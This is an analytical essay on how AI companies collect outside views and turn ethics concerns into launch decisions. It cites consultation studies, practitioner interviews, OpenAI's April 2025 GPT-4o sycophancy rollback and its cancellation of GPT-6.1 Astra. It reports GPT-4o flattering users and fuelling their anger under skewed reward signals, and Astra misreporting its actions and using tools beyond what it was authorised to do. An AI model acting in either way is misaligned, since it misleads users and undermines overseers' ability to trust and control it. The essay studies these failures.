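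| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred for more research and product work |

OpenAI therefore adopted the public's view where it fitted the existing principles, but not where it would have changed something important. OpenAI's reasons have some merit. Someone who judges one persuasive message can't see the effect of a campaign that sends ten million, each written for its reader. Participants also didn't have to weigh adult content against the safety of children. These are good reasons to discuss the questions further with the participants, but OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to them.

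The 80% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model that applied the rules had learned from human preferences and may have interpreted vague passages in the way most people would like. OpenAI gives no figures for how its models behaved before and after the wording changed.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), made the public's reasons easier to use by publishing about 15,000 criteria for responses to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria, and the rest were ready-made. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The criteria include encouraging the parent to express unconditional love and suggesting ways to start the conversation. One version of GPT-5 met both of these criteria, and another met neither. A developer can act on that difference, whereas a preference for the first answer,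 given without reasons, might have reflected its length or tone.

To check whether the criteria predicted people's preferences, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new responses. When two responses had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching it in about 75% of comparisons. A shorter version, with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, did about as well, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. An unusual but important objection from one teenager could be left out of this version. OpenAI presents the criteria as a way to study models, not as something it has trained them on.

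### Reading a prompt as the model receives it

Engineers sometimes apply a kind of perspective-taking to the model itself. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, gets information about its tools only from the descriptions that engineers write. Someone who has worked on a tool for months can easily overlook what its description leaves out, just as participants in the answering-machine experiments had trouble ignoring what they knew about Tom. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) recommends describing a tool as one would to a new colleague. For example, a field called "user" could hold a name or a number, so "user_id" is clearer.

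In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic tells developers to "think like your agents". Its engineers did this by running agents with the exact prompts and tools from the real system and watching them work step by step. They saw some agents keep searching when they already had enough results, and others choose the wrong tool. Anthropic also had a model try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

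The 40% measures the effect of having a model test and rewrite a description. Anthropic did not compare engineers who had read prompts from the agent's position with engineers who hadn't. The figure also concerns speed, and a faster agent does not necessarily treat people better. Still, an engineer can run an instruction and find out within minutes if they misjudged how a model would read it, but they may never find out if they misjudged a teenager.

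### Outside views and access to the model

Outside judgements have stronger evidence behind them than role-play, but the comparison is not quite fair because the people who ran these projects could retrain a model or propose changes to its rules, and most workshop participants can't. In the teenage example, a worry got through all five steps only about 8% of the time. If the staff who train the model ask teenagers to rate replies and then train on the ratings, the first three steps are complete, and only the test and the release decision remain. At the same illustrative 60% per step, the chance of passing both is 36%. The consultation would look more than four times as effective as the workshop even if the teenagers' ratings were no better than the engineers' guesses.

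A consultation also begins with choices made inside the company. OpenAI mapped the possible harms before asking outside experts to review its definitions, and it chose the prompts that the public saw. Huang and colleagues supplied 21 statements to start the voting and decided which proposals were out of scope. A company won't hire a psychologist to write replies to lonely teenagers if nobody there has thought about those users. A role-play could therefore be worthwhile even if it only makes a team ask the right people. The published accounts of these projects don't describe any workshop having this effect, but companies may not record where an idea came from.

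Ali and colleagues' method could separate the value of outside views from the value of access. One group of engineers would rate a few hundred mild replies while imagining they were fifteen, a second group would give their own opinions, and teenagers would rate the same replies. Researchers would train three copies of a model the same way, one on each set of ratings, and ask other teenagers to judge the results without knowing which copy produced them.

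The accuracy experiments suggest that the first two copies would do about equally well and the third would do best. But its lead might be small, since switching between groups of raters changed Ali and colleagues' scores by no more than 0.05. If the difference were that small for teenagers too, a company could reasonably rely on its engineers' guesses for ordinary replies and save its consultations for conversations where a mistake would do the most harm.

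## What companies do with the concerns raised

A company can learn from a role-play, a tester, a clinician or the teenagers themselves that its chatbot puts off lonely teenagers. Somebody must then decide whether the problem justifies changing the model or delaying its launch. Until recently, most of what outsiders knew about such decisions came from interviews with the people who raise concerns.

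### Concerns without an owner

Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). Fairness work at the practitioners' companies was often ad hoc and depended on individual advocates. The researchers concluded that a checklist could give those advocates some formal backing, but that its success would depend on the company's culture.

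For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners about how a company's structure helps or hinders responsible AI work, and found that a lack of accountability was one of the main obstacles. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) similarly describes earlier research that found weak, unaccountable decision-making and a haphazard choice of projects. When nobody is accountable, a concern can go unaddressed without anyone rejecting it. For example, the interface team might agree that the worry about teenagers is real but call it a question for the model team. The model team might be waiting for the policy staff, who plan to look at it after the launch.

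Some technology companies employ people to bring ethics into product development. Ali, Smart and Christin (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied these workers and called them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for new practices inside the company. The workers struggled to get attention in a workplace organised around product launches. Their companies rewarded progress on metrics, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations were a third barrier. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) notes that reorganisations can also cause a loss of knowledge. An engineer who promised to fix a problem may be moved to other work before fixing it.

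As a result, people who raised ethical issues took considerable personal risks, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. This complicates the case for mixed teams. A company may hire people from an affected group because they notice insults that others miss, but those employees may also have the most to lose by reporting them.

For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) looked beyond AI companies, surveying 115 software practitioners and interviewing 21, on five continents, about their own ethical concerns. These ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, partly because they feared for their jobs and partly because their employers' incentives worked against it. The researchers conclude that ethics programmes should help engineers gain the power to act,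 not just help them identify problems. If they are right, better role-play would help engineers identify problems, which they already do fairly well.

### What fairness competes with

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners whose experience covered 23 countries. The practitioners understood fairness reasonably well but documented fairness requirements inconsistently, and their projects often gave fairness a lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features.

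Vague wording makes a requirement easy to postpone. Boufaied and colleagues give the example of a rule that a loan system must treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. A developer can't test this without choosing a measure of fairness, and reasonable measures can conflict.

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In the first group 50 would repay a loan, and in the second 20 would. In both groups, the model approves 80% of the people who would repay, and 80% of its approvals are correct. It therefore approves 40 good applicants and 10 bad ones in the first group, and 16 good and 4 bad in the second. The model treats the groups alike by those two measures, but it approves 10 of the 50 applicants who would not repay in the first group (20%), compared with 4 of 80 in the second (5%). Somebody has to choose which measure counts, and an engineer who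 leaves a workshop determined to be fair may not have the authority to make that choice.

For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched 11 practitioners try two fairness toolkits on a model that allocates tutoring, and surveyed 56 others. Practitioners sometimes misused the toolkits, largely because their workplaces allowed too little time for fairness work.

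### What interviews cannot establish

Interviews are good for learning how a concern gets lost, because the person who raised it remembers the meetings, but they can't show how often this happens. Someone whose concern led to a quick fix may have forgotten it, while someone who spent a year on a lost argument has a reason to volunteer for the study. The studies agree with one another, but this is only mildly reassuring because most of them recruit people who already care about the subject.

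An interview also gives one side of a disagreement. The interviewee may have been wrong about the harm, or another team may have fixed the problem without telling them. To find out whether a concern changed the product or the release decision, a researcher would need the company's list of concerns, the later versions of the product and the reasons for each decision. Companies rarely publish any of these, but OpenAI has published some of this information for one release that went badly.

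### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains on several weighted reward signals, and it believes the changes together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

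An invented example shows how this can happen. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest reply wins. If users' ratings get 30% of the weight, the totals are

honest: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

and training now favours flattery, although the main signal still counts for more than twice as much.

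Before the launch, OpenAI had the following evidence.

| Source of evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Launch tests for sycophancy | None existed |

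The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update, mainly because users had reacted well to it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The trial was badly suited to finding this kind of harm. If the update seriously harms one user in 10,000 each week, a week's trial with 5,000 users would have a 61% chance of including no cases. Among 500 million users, the same rate means 50,000 people a week. Any case that did occur in the trial might have counted in the model's favour, because someone who has just heard that their anger is justified may well press thumbs-up.

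This complicates the finding that asking people works better than imagining their views. OpenAI had, in a sense, asked its users, and their answers helped to make the model worse. But a thumbs-up only records whether someone liked a reply at that moment, whereas the couples in the accuracy experiments said what they thought about a subject. The expert testers, who were experienced model designers, had no such data and relied on what OpenAI calls "judgment and taste", yet their assessment was more accurate.

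The testers' success is easy to overstate. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also went back to their remarks after it knew the outcome. If testers feel uneasy about many updates, their unease is weak evidence against any one of them. Suppose they are uneasy about 8 updates in 20, including the only two that turn out to be harmful. Then three out of four warnings are false alarms, though delaying all eight updates by a week might still be worthwhile to catch the two harmful ones. OpenAI's account does not include the figures needed to judge this.

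By Sunday, April 27, the company knew the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the company had no launch test for either.

OpenAI then promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to stop a launch, based on qualitative signals, even when user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. The promise to act on qualitative signals matters most for workshops, because it gives unquantified concerns a formal place in the launch decision.

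### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The model was due in October for use in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision.

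GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether it did only what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model used outside tools and services in ways its task did not cover, without asking permission. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

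When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it was using its deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches. Seventeen months later, deception was one reason a launch was stopped, so the company seems to have kept at least part of its promise.

The promise to act on qualitative signals is harder to check, because the Astra decision was based on evaluations. A tester's feeling that a reply would hurt a lonely teenager resembles the evidence OpenAI overruled in 2025 more than the evidence it acted on in 2026. The risks also differed. A model that exceeds its instructions while operating someone's computer can do damage that a business customer will notice at once, and OpenAI had become much more worried about security over the summer.

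Stopping the launch may also have hurt OpenAI less than it appears to. Gangwar points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also reports that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. The cancelled launch shows that safety staff can win an argument, which the interviews might have led readers to doubt, but one case is little evidence of how often they win.

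Researchers gave the model tasks and compared its actions with its own account of them. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone imagined being a user, so this evidence also gives no support to perspective-taking in particular.

### Who can stop a launch

Who can stop a model depends on the kind of harm. For the most severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as it stood in April 2025, sets out who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development.

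The advisers therefore have no veto. Leadership, which is also responsible for the company's revenue, makes the final decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the details may have changed.

OpenAI has used its authority to delay a model that was still in development. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of the training for Astra. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one on August 28, after setting new safety and security requirements. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs,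 according to Constantin. Users can't see this monitoring, so a company that only wanted to look safe would be unlikely to spend that much on it.

These commitments can weaken under competition. OpenAI has said that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to pause in similar circumstances but withdrew the pledge in February, arguing that the world would be less safe if one company stopped while its rivals continued. In November, however, its chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

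AI companies' safety policies commonly include conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These conditions concern dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a chatbot that gives a lonely fifteen-year-old a slightly cold answer would not trigger them. The industry's strongest safeguards therefore apply to the problems that role-play is least likely to uncover, and the concerns raised in a workshop depend on newer, less formal rules about a model's behaviour.

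### Money that waits for an ethics review

Stanford University has tried giving an ethics review authority over funding at the start of a project. Researchers who seek grants from a large AI institute at the university must complete the Ethics and Society Review before the institute releases the money. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the review after its first year.

Applicants write a short statement with their proposal. In it, they name the most serious risks to society and to groups within it, state the principles they will follow to reduce those risks, and explain how the research design applies them. For example, researchers who build a system to keep students from dropping out might realise that it could learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep enrolled. They could then add a collaborator who studies marginalised communities and test whether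 the system works for different groups.

A panel reads the statements of the projects that the institute wants to fund. Its members have come from fields including computer science, medicine, history and anthropology. They can send back questions, suggest collaborators or point out further risks. In rare cases they can also recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision, much as OpenAI's leadership does.

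The panel considered 41 proposals in the first year. It most often raised concerns about harms to minority groups, research plans that left out affected people, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Afterwards, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design, and all respondents were willing to go through it again.

The second figure measures satisfaction. The first is more interesting, but it relies on researchers' accounts of their own work, and "influenced" could mean a new set of participants or one extra paragraph. Bernstein and colleagues, who created the review, had outside researchers conduct the interviews, but they had no comparison group of projects without a review. A change in a research plan also does not necessarily change a system that people use.

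Some researchers may have changed their plans simply because they had to write the statement, which is a form of perspective-taking tied to funding. All of the large proposals went back and forth with the panel at least once, but only 29% of the smaller ones did. If 35 of the 41 proposals were small, which seems likely from the figures, about 16 projects (39%) had such an exchange, compared with the 58% of survey respondents who reported an influence. The respondents may not have been typical, though, so this explanation is only a possibility.

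The review also avoids two weaknesses of Google's workshops. Everyone who wants the funding must take part, so the review reaches people who would never volunteer. It also happens before researchers have settled on their data and methods, when changes are easy to make. The founders suggest that a company could attach a similar condition to permission to hire staff. For AI developers, it might work even better to attach the condition to computing power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement-learning run. A written concern could then delay training, provided that someone outside the team under pressure to finish reads the document.

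### The charge of ethics-washing

Critics use the term "ethics-washing" for ethics work that improves a company's reputation without changing its products. The charge can apply even when everyone involved is sincere. A company can employ thoughtful people, pay for good workshops and publish principles that its staff believe in, while still making every important decision according to launch dates and revenue. Sincere participants even make the ethics work more convincing. Ali, Smart and Christin found much the same separation inside workplaces whose policies, practices and outcomes had little connection with one another.

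On this view, an exercise can do harm beyond wasting time. It gives worried employees a place to express a concern and the feeling that the company has heard it, so they may be less likely to refuse the work or complain in public. Asking engineers to feel responsible also draws attention away from the executives who set the deadline. The engineers Widder and colleagues studied had empathy but lacked the power to change what they were building.

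More formal procedures may not solve the problem, because they can turn into symbolic compliance. Bernstein and colleagues cite this risk as a reason they are glad to be able to change their own review's methods freely.

Defenders of the exercises reply that culture has to come before formal rules. A review board can act only on the concerns that reach it, so someone first has to notice a problem and feel entitled to mention it. The GPT-4o case supports this reply. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, expert testers and the authority to delay the release, but nobody turned a vague unease into a specific warning. A tester who had spent ten minutes imagining an angry user might have tried a few angry messages and come back with transcripts, which are much harder to overrule than a feeling. This is speculation, but it is one way perspective-taking could plausibly help.

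The reply is weaker as an account of how companies change. Within days of a public failure, OpenAI made behaviour a reason to stop a launch; the change did not come from a gradual improvement in its culture. The stricter training rules of 2026 also followed an incident. Culture may have determined how the company responded, which outsiders would not be able to see, but in both cases they could see that the rule came after a failure. A company can also say for years that it is still working on its culture.

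Both sides could be right about different companies. The charge fits a company where no one has to answer the concerns that the exercises produce, while the defence fits one where someone must answer them and the exercises improve the answers. Counting workshops or asking participants whether they found them meaningful cannot show which kind of company it is.

### What follow-through requires

The concerns that change a product, rather than just being recorded in meeting minutes, seem to be those that have a named owner, a written requirement, a test, and someone with the authority to delay the product.

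| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra | Stanford's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Researchers outside the launch process | The safety staff under Jain | The applicants |
| Written requirement | The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy | A safety standard for release | A statement of risks and remedies |
| Test | None for sycophancy | Two evaluations, compared with the previous model | The panel's judgement |
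| Authority to delay | Available but not used | Used | The money waits for the review |

Three cases can't prove that all four are necessary, especially since the list was drawn up after the outcomes were known. The security workshops fit the pattern, because the check that lasted a year was the one developers had built into their software process. Google's Responsibility Objectives include the written requirement and sometimes an owner, but usually no test and no power over the release.

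For the teenage chatbot, the task should be assigned to a role instead of a named person, so that it still has an owner after a reorganisation. The requirement from the role-play, to stay warm and encourage offline contact, is specific enough to test, but the test needs enough conversations to detect a change. If the current model gives a cold reply in 5% of simulated conversations and the new one in 8%, 100 conversations with each model would be too few. The standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points, larger than the expected difference of 3 points, so the test would often miss the change or even rank the worse model higher. With 1,000 conversations each, the standard error falls to 1.1 points and the difference is fairly clear.

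The company should also fix the pass mark before it sees the scores. By the time a model is ready, many people have worked on it for months and the user trial may look excellent, so a result just below the pass mark will seem close enough. OpenAI's testers raised their doubts about GPT-4o at that stage, when the company had good numbers and no agreed rule for how much weight to give those doubts.
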